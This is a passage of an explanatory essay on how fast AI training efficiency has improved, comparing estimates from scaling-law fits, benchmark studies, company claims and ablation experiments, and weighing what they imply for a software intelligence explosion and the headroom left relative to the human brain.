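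Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The researchers estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. They compared about 90 versions of the equation, most of them without E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. The ten versions that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

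A fit of this kind uses far more data than a retraining study and costs much less, but it relies on the equation being right. This one assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, and that an improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) disputes this last assumption. Developers also adopted better methods at the same time as they made training runs larger, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

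Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain even half that large in their data. One reason is that nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything close to the compute used in 2023, so there is no 2014 model to compare at that scale.

Anson Ho, who led the study, has since become more doubtful of it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's February 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes Parker Whitfill's objection that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and that ignoring this could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

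### Comparing released models on benchmarks

Loss on old Wikipedia articles is a poor indicator of whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Benchmarks measure these abilities more directly, but most are useful for only a year or two. No single test covers a long period, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later models score near 100% on easy ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

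score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and s is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the scale can compare two models that have no test in common.

The next step was to relate capability to training compute:

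capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute to an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation at several sizes in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

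Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. Llama 2 alone implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three generations together range from 1x to 50x. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also tracked the models with the best recipes, whether or not those models were the most capable, and got about 9x a year.

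In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a simpler method that doesn't need k. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with more data was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

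Some of these lines are based on very few models. The slope was 2x a year at a score of 50, which only two models had reached, and about 30,000x a year at a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x. The commenter withdrew the claim but had other objections, such as that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The two still made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would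 fall in a year, with Scher saying 20x and the commenter about 13x.

Scher's method also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. He compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote out long chains of reasoning and cost more to run. The longer reasoning doesn't account for the whole gain, because the two base models were also very close in ability before any training in reasoning.

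Epoch AI's review includes a cruder check that compares GPT models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher. The comparison implies that training efficiency improves 2x to 5x a year. Ho's best guess for all training stages together is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

| Source | What it measured | Time for compute needed to halve | Yearly factor |
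|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 9 months (4–25) | 2.5x (1.4–8x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language model loss, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | 4.6 months | 6x (1–50x) |
| Scher | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 2–3 months | 16–60x |

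The studies in the table differ in task, period and method, and the last two include some gains from training after pretraining, so the steady acceleration the table appears to show may not be real. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a change of pace within their own data. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but other cut-off years showed little difference.

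### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figure measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first shows it. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model a developer could train with a given amount of compute. The argument about takeoff mainly concerns the frontier, because the most capable AI in the world has no better model to imitate.

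Catching up can be much faster because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute.

Suppose one lab trains the world's best model with 10^25 FLOP, and a second lab distils it at the same ratio. The second lab needs 3×10^23 FLOP to come close to the same ability, so catch-up efficiency has improved about 33x. But the copy is no better than the original and couldn't have been made without the first lab's 10^25 FLOP training run. Neither lab has learned how to get a more capable model out of 10^25 FLOP, so efficiency at the frontier hasn't improved.

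Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and they may be able to read how someone reached it. Avoiding the leader's waste counts as an efficiency gain for them too, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3.

Frontier progress could still be the faster of the two by some measures. If an old method gains very little from extra compute at today's scale, it may need enormously more compute to match a new method. No one can check this directly, because it would be very expensive to train a model that large with an outdated method.

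The available evidence suggests that compute has mattered more than better techniques at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most advances there to larger training runs. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better techniques had their largest effects in smaller, cheaper models. The paper covers only models without reasoning training, so it leaves out one of the main recent improvements.

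### Magic's fiftyfold saving

In September 2026 the start-up Magic reported a far larger gain, in pretraining. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), one of Magic's models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's training run cost about half a million dollars.

Magic measured loss per byte because models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable. It tested on text kept out of its training data, including private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Magic's model, trained with 1.6×10^23 FLOP, had the same loss on the code as DeepSeek's model, trained with 9.7×10^24 FLOP. A curve fitted through several of Magic's runs puts the reduction in training compute at 48x on code, 45x on research papers and 127x on mathematics. A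 run ten times larger had lower loss than all four open models in the comparison on all three kinds of text.

The company reports this multiplier for its own unreleased product, based on tests that it designed and that include its own codebase. It also prioritized code and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so the multiplier would be smaller for a model meant to know about everything.

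The models Magic compared itself with were also somewhat behind the best. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier by three to six months by its developer's own account (Willison 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Magic estimates that the newer Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, one of the four open models. Dividing Magic's lead over Kimi K2 by those figures gives a lead of about 9x to 23x over these newer models, depending on the kind of text.

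Models with equal loss also differed in skill. After brief further training on mathematics, the Magic model that had matched DeepSeek's loss solved 31% of a set of competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, though it had presumably received far more training of that kind. Magic's larger model solved 72%.

Magic credits the saving to tens of separate changes whose benefits multiply, and says its current method is 505 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024. Part of that gain was catching up. By Magic's own measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro's method is 5.6 times as efficient as Magic's 2024 method, and the method used for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, another of the open models, is 24 times as efficient. That makes Magic's current method about 21 times as efficient as Nemotron 3's.

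### Amodei's estimate and the charge of double counting

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training efficiency was improving by "maybe ~4x/year". Anthropic can see its own training costs but doesn't publish them in detail. He wrote that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers" of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally about 10x. A 2x multiplier would, for example, cut the cost of reaching a given score on a coding test from $10 million to $5 million.

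Amodei started from a figure of 1.68x a year that his team published in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months. He thought progress had probably sped up since then. He also noted that the 2020 figure left out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it.

Byrnes found the guess hard to believe. At 4x a year, efficiency would have improved about 16,000-fold in seven years, and he thought even a cautious reading of the essay implied at least 3,000-fold. He estimated that, apart from the Transformer (the design almost all large language models use), changes to the core learning algorithm had improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018. He suspected that much of the difference came from counting hardware progress twice.

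As the last section described, this could happen when engineers recover chip utilisation that was lost in moving to a larger cluster. In Byrnes's other example, a company buys chips with fast low-precision arithmetic and adapts its training code to use it. If this makes training 1.3 times cheaper, the company's engineers may call it a 1.3x multiplier, but an outsider will already have counted the same saving as cheaper hardware.

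Several readers defended Amodei. One pointed out that he had given a rate for the present, not for the past seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when there should have been more easy gains to find. The reader replied that far more researchers now work on the problem. Another reader had assumed that the multipliers included better training data, which would make 4x easier to believe. Byrnes thought that Amodei's wording didn't fit that interpretation.

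The objection about hardware seems right, but it doesn't change the estimate much. Amodei writes that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better methods, and his examples are in dollars. So his 4x is most naturally read as a fall in the cost of reaching a given ability. Measuring progress that way is fine, but multiplying the figure by the growth in training compute would be a mistake.

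For example, suppose a company doubles its spending while chips deliver 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar. Its training compute grows 2.6x. Its effective compute grows 8x, which is the doubled spending times 4, because the 4x already includes the cheaper chips. Multiplying 2.6 by 4 would count the cheaper chips twice and give 10.4x. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) proposes avoiding this kind of error by separating the arithmetic needed to train a model from the efficiency with which chips and code perform it.

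Byrnes cites an estimate that FLOP per dollar grows by about 30% a year. Dividing Amodei's 4x by this growth leaves about 3x a year, close to the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. Accounting for recovered hardware utilisation would lower the figure further, but only by a limited amount.

### What the gains say about a ceiling

When a more efficient training method is found, the earlier method must have had at least that much headroom. If Magic's figures are right, DeepSeek V4 Pro's method had at least 45x of headroom in April 2026 on each of Magic's three main tests, though the figure for mathematics papers alone was 21x. DeepSeek's engineers were not careless, and Amodei had praised the company's earlier work on efficiency. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, researchers took three years to find about 20x of headroom in the language-model methods of 2020.

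Many people had therefore already worked on the efficiency of these methods, as the first premise of the argument for a gradual takeoff requires, and the methods were still not close to a ceiling. Some of this is consistent with the quick-ceiling view, because the estimates cover the whole field, and a steady overall rate could come from a series of methods that each ran out of improvements quickly before a better one replaced it.

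None of these measurements can show how much headroom will remain when AI reaches human level. Faster progress uses up headroom sooner. If 1,000x remained today, gains of 3x a year would exhaust it in a little over six years, and gains of 10x a year would exhaust it in three. The yearly rate could stay high until shortly before the headroom runs out, so the argument could still be right about human-level AI even though it would have been wrong about every earlier generation of models.

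## Where the efficiency gains came from

Training efficiency can improve at the same yearly rate for different reasons. If the gains come from thousands of small, independent improvements, a laboratory using AI systems as researchers could expect to find more of them on the chips it already owns. But progress might slow once the laboratory's compute stopped growing if the gains come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger.

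An example from Ho in Epoch AI's review makes the second explanation tempting. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look very different.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so details from early in a text tend to fade. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to look back at every earlier token directly. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once.

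*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to account for the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team built a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and retrained the model each time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor score, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of one in 200, but it was the lowest that all versions could reach.

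| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (a simple step inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation (rescaling numbers to keep training stable) | After each block | Before each block | 1.87x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05x |
| Rule for updating the weights | SGD | AdamW | 1.67x |

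No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern Transformer should have been 3.55x as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33x as efficient. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer increased efficiency 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x.

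The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts weren't designed for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A company's list of compute multipliers can exaggerate its progress in the same way. Ten improvements that each gave 1.2x when tested alone would multiply to about 6x, but the company may have gained much less.

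Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so the team took estimates from other research: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better training data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives a total of about 76x. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers with from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. They fitted the usual curve, L = E + A·C^(-α), with E set at 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components therefore hardly changed how quickly loss falls with compute, but replacing the LSTM with a Transformer changed it a lot. At these exponents, halving the avoidable loss (L − E) takes about 1,700 times more compute for a modern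 Transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM.

The Transformer's lead grew as the loss fell, from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a lead of about 77x.

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake that had made leading models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into a larger model rather than more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

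According to the formulas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule saves more compute as runs get larger. For a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. At that scale, a developer using the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss. The saving is only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP and about 18x at 10^24.

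The total for 2023 then looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 1.9 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 1.4 |
| All together | about 3,360x | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the team's own curves could explain the gap. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together give only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years, so someone who trained only tiny models would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

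A single improvement can look like a steady series of inventions if it helps more at larger scales. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new method is 1.1x as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 4x as efficient at 10^25. Suppose a developer adopts the method at once, makes its training runs ten times larger every year, and invents nothing else. As its runs grow from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, its efficiency gain over the old method would still rise from 1.1x to 4x over five years.

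| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 1.1x |
| 1 | 10^21 | 1.4x |
| 2 | 10^22 | 1.8x |
| 3 | 10^23 | 2.4x |
| 4 | 10^24 | 3.1x |
| 5 | 10^25 | 4.0x |

An outsider who compares each year's model with the old method will see efficiency improve by about 30% a year. But if the developer's training runs had stayed at 10^20 FLOP, the gain would have stayed at 1.1x.

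The choice of comparison matters just as much. In the team's projection, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over Transformers that use all their parameters on every token stays at 2x.

It is less certain whether Ho and colleagues were misled in this way. As a reader of Byrnes's post pointed out, their data include models from different years with similar compute, so a fit can in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs, though the estimates would be very noisy.

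### How firm the reconstruction is

The experiments were tiny by modern standards. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. Ho thinks the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence, but objects that the paper's first version projected out to 10^23 FLOP from LSTM runs that stayed below 10^17. The revised version still projects across five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 figure. Scale dependence could change at larger scales, and nobody has trained a huge LSTM to check.

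The result is very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total falls to 485x, which would leave most of the 22,000x unexplained. If the difference is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860x, which would more than cover it. In both cases, the Transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of what the team could explain.

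Another weakness is that part of the gap may come from unequal tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues mention a precedent in which many researchers thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until one group found settings that made SGD nearly as good.

The experiments also covered few innovations. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed well over a dozen techniques from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the team hadn't tested, including Muon, which the reader estimated gave an efficiency gain of about 2x. A team member replied that these techniques were important, but that the team had deliberately covered only the period up to mid-2023 because the estimate they were trying to explain ended then too.

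Even within that period, the 2x for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. A comment under MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper suggests why other comparisons find smaller gains. A model that uses one eighth of its parameters at a time gains about 3x, but only if it is trained on about three times as many tokens per active parameter. An experiment that trains mixture-of-experts and dense models on the same number of tokens per active parameter will therefore miss some of the benefit.

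Magic's 48x saving on code, if correct, is harder to fit into this picture because it is far larger than the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues found outside the two big changes. Larger training runs can't explain it, since Magic's run was much smaller than DeepSeek's. Magic's choice of training text probably explains some of it, and the MIT experiments left that factor out.

### Better algorithms or better text

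Byrnes relied heavily on the MIT results when he divided progress in language models into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the Transformer, mixture of experts and new update rules.
- Techniques that let a model work with long documents without running out of memory.
- Optimisation for a particular set of chips, which always has a ceiling.
- Better data, including work by paid experts, text written by other models, and filtering.
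- Changes that efficiency doesn't measure well, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning, images and tools.

Byrnes's limit of 10x since 2018 applies to the first category, excluding the Transformer and well-chosen settings. That is about 30% a year. He combined roughly 3x for mixture of experts, under 1.5x for five smaller changes the paper covered, and a guess of 2x for everything it omitted. He first guessed 3–5x, then raised it after readers sent him more examples.

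What counts as an efficiency gain is debatable. One reader wanted to include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, because a small model trained that way can match a larger one trained without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. If that counts as algorithmic progress, Byrnes's limit is too low for AI as a whole, but it may still hold for pretraining.

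Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the skills they want. They have also spent heavily on data. Ho mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge saw signs that algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, including the Muon optimizer, new designs from DeepSeek and Google, and the success of reinforcement learning. But he thought reinforcement learning's success also depended partly on data, because a model must already be able to solve some problems before it can learn from rewards.

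Outsiders often find it hard to tell the two apart. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two families of open models from 2023 used to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The reader who raised this example saw no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain the difference. Byrnes suggested that books might explain it, because Gopher's data collection had 2.1 terabytes of them and the open models' collection had about 0.1. He acknowledged that DeepMind might also have had better settings or undisclosed methods.

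An experiment from September 2026 directly compared the gains from better data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x, while better recipes over the same period cut it by 3.7x.

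The 3.7x gain is compatible with Byrnes's limit because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Applying both improvements together raised efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x, which overstates the combined gain, as multiplying also did in the MIT experiments.

The researchers warned that data quality may matter less at the frontier. Poor text uses up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has enough to still learn from the rest of the data. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helped less as compute increased, and that with enough compute, no filtering was best.

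Better recipes may be worth more than 3.7x, for a different reason. Many changes to models make large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or by fitting the work into memory. Small models rarely have those problems, so the experiment showed little or no benefit from such changes. It also left out gains from faster code and better tokenisers.

To some extent, better data and scale dependence explain different measurements. The 22,000x estimate is based on loss on fixed collections of text, which Byrnes points out improves only slightly with better training data. Better data raises benchmark scores far more, and the faster estimates of progress use those scores. Ho thinks both explanations are important but isn't sure that they add up to the measured rates. He notes that AI became considerably more capable in the year before his review without much growth in training compute,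 which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

This evidence partly supports the gradual-takeoff argument that training efficiency would quickly reach a ceiling. Once developers had settled on the Transformer, refining it brought modest efficiency gains at small scale. There seems to be more left to gain from better data, and automated researchers may be well suited to selecting it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past improvements in training text look like things such researchers could find by trying different collections and measuring the results. This approach depends on the supply of text lasting.

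### If compute stops growing

A software intelligence explosion would happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Before the MIT paper appeared, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports their conclusion that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and prove, which makes such an explosion harder. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, and one commenter on their work expected the intelligence explosion to be an anticlimax.

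Forethought used the paper's first version to estimate how much slower efficiency would have improved if compute hadn't grown. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155x, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that slower progress came from the move to Transformers, so progress would have been far slower in a period without a comparable invention.

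Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, that if two changes produced nearly all the gains, nobody knows what a third would do. Forethought takes this seriously. Some methods may only become useful, or noticeable, above a certain amount of compute, so past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers would find at a new scale. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might turn up many methods that were of no use at 10^27. A developer that had just reached human level by building its largest model yet would have a new supply of researchers to explore a scale at which few people had worked.

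Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but doesn't rule it out. He thinks it is probably hard to invent methods that give large gains without more compute, since people would otherwise have found them. He adds that this may not apply to better data, so AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better training tasks.

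Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates measured progress but argues that the effect is probably small. He focuses on the returns to research (r), because any estimate of r based on an inflated efficiency rate will also be inflated. His example uses only invented numbers.

Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3x. Some of that gain exists only because the new methods were used in a larger training run. To exclude that part, the company has to train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 compute budget and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it.

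| Comparison | Compute with 2026 methods (FLOP) | Compute needed with 2025 methods (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company measured it | 3×10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3x |
| With compute held at the 2025 level | 10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5x |

The usual calculation gives 1.7 doublings a year instead of 1.3, so it overstates the pace by about a third. The error is small because compute only tripled between the two models. Davidson suspects that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows even less in that time. Measuring progress often also stops a company from counting an old invention repeatedly. In the earlier table, a developer that compared each year's method with the previous year's would have counted the new method once, at 1.1x, and recorded no progress after that.

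This defence works for figures that companies calculate this way, but it is much weaker for estimates that compare methods a decade apart, such as the 22,000x. Even for company figures, the size of the correction depends on how steeply the newest methods improve with scale, and Davidson had to use a made-up value for that. He asks AI companies to publish the smaller comparison runs that would show the real one.

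## How much improvement remains at human level

Nobody has built the first human-level AI yet, so people can only estimate how much headroom its training method will have.

The room for improvement depends heavily on how efficiently the first human-level AI is trained. Suppose the best feasible method could train such an AI with 10^22 FLOP. If developers reach human level mainly by buying chips, and first succeed with a run of 10^28 FLOP, training compute could still fall by a factor of a million. If they get there mainly through better methods, and first succeed with 10^25 FLOP, it could fall by a factor of a thousand. Measuring from today's models would also count the savings that people will find on the way to human level, which the first human-level AI could not make again.

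Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give the most detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain between the first AI that can automate AI research and the limits of software. They add three more when they start from the AI of 2025 instead. Their calculation, like most of this kind, begins with the human brain.

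### A lifetime of computation

The brain shows that a physical system can learn to do AI research, and it gives a rough idea of how much computation the learning takes. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated for the funder Open Philanthropy how fast a computer would have to be to match it. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP per second was probably enough, within a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to

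10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The ends of Carlsmith's range give 10^22 and 10^26. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell considers that range needlessly wide because it includes too many poorly informed estimates. Cannell prefers to count synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 2×10^14 of them, each active about once every two seconds, and each event is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

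| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), Cannell's estimate | 10^25 | 10x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), Magic's figure | 9.7×10^24 | 10x |
| First AI to automate AI research, Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 10^28 | 10,000x |

Leading American companies rarely publish their training compute, but their largest runs probably use well over 10^25 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 10^28 FLOP is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by 2030. If the first human-level AI needs 10^28 FLOP, it will learn with about 10,000 times as much computation as a person does, or between 100 and 1 million times as much across Carlsmith's range for the human figure.

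This counts as room for improvement only if the trained AI and the brain do about equally useful work per operation. Forethought assumes that they do, in which case a laboratory with 10^21 FLOP per second could run the equivalent of a million people, or a thousand for each of its thousand human researchers. An AI that took 10,000 times as much compute to train but did better work per operation would be less wasteful than the comparison suggests.

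The 10^24 FLOP estimate may also omit much of the learning, since a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But the human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most six billion bits, and only part of it concerns the brain. Cannell estimates that an adult's synapses hold about 10^15 bits. The genome can therefore encode a wiring plan, learning rules and drives such as curiosity, but not most of what an adult knows. A developer would need to find equally good rules only once and could then use them to train any number of models. The search may be very expensive, but it wouldn't raise the compute needed for each training run.

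Brains and chips also compute differently. A synapse stores a number and computes with it in the same place, while a chip has to fetch the number from memory. Most neurons are silent at any moment, whereas chips are best at dense arithmetic. To account for these differences, Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* treats 10^14 synaptic operations as perhaps 10^16 FLOP on a GPU. It estimates that human-level training would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is two to four orders of magnitude less than a 10^28 FLOP run.

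Even a count of synapses might underestimate the brain's computation. In a 2021 study, it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. But much of that detail may do nothing useful. Steven Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically although it only needs to be on or off.

### Children hear far fewer words

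Data efficiency, meaning how little data a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, is a separate quantity. Some methods need less data because they use more compute, so a large gap in data efficiency doesn't necessarily mean that training compute could be reduced by a lot.

A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while recent open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, 150,000 to 400,000 times as many. The June 2026 post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would usually take more compute.

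Comparing a person with years of experience to a network that starts from nothing is unfair. Teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but they have already spent 16 years or more learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers redrew a simple video game to make its ladders, monsters and platforms unrecognizable. People took over 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with less than two for the original.

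Children also get far more data than the word count suggests. The post estimates what reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of 12:

10^6 nerve fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 (for the second eye) × 2×10^8 waking seconds = 2.4×10^15 bits

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens holds 1.6×10^14 bits, at about 4 bits per token. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. Hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total, according to a guess in the post.

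Byrnes replied that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He believes vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. If he is right, a blind child receives at most about a seventh as much information as the text collection holds, and still learns to think. The post's guess about the other senses implies a much larger total for the blind child. Both figures are uncertain, but the example is evidence against explaining human intelligence mainly by the volume of sensory data.

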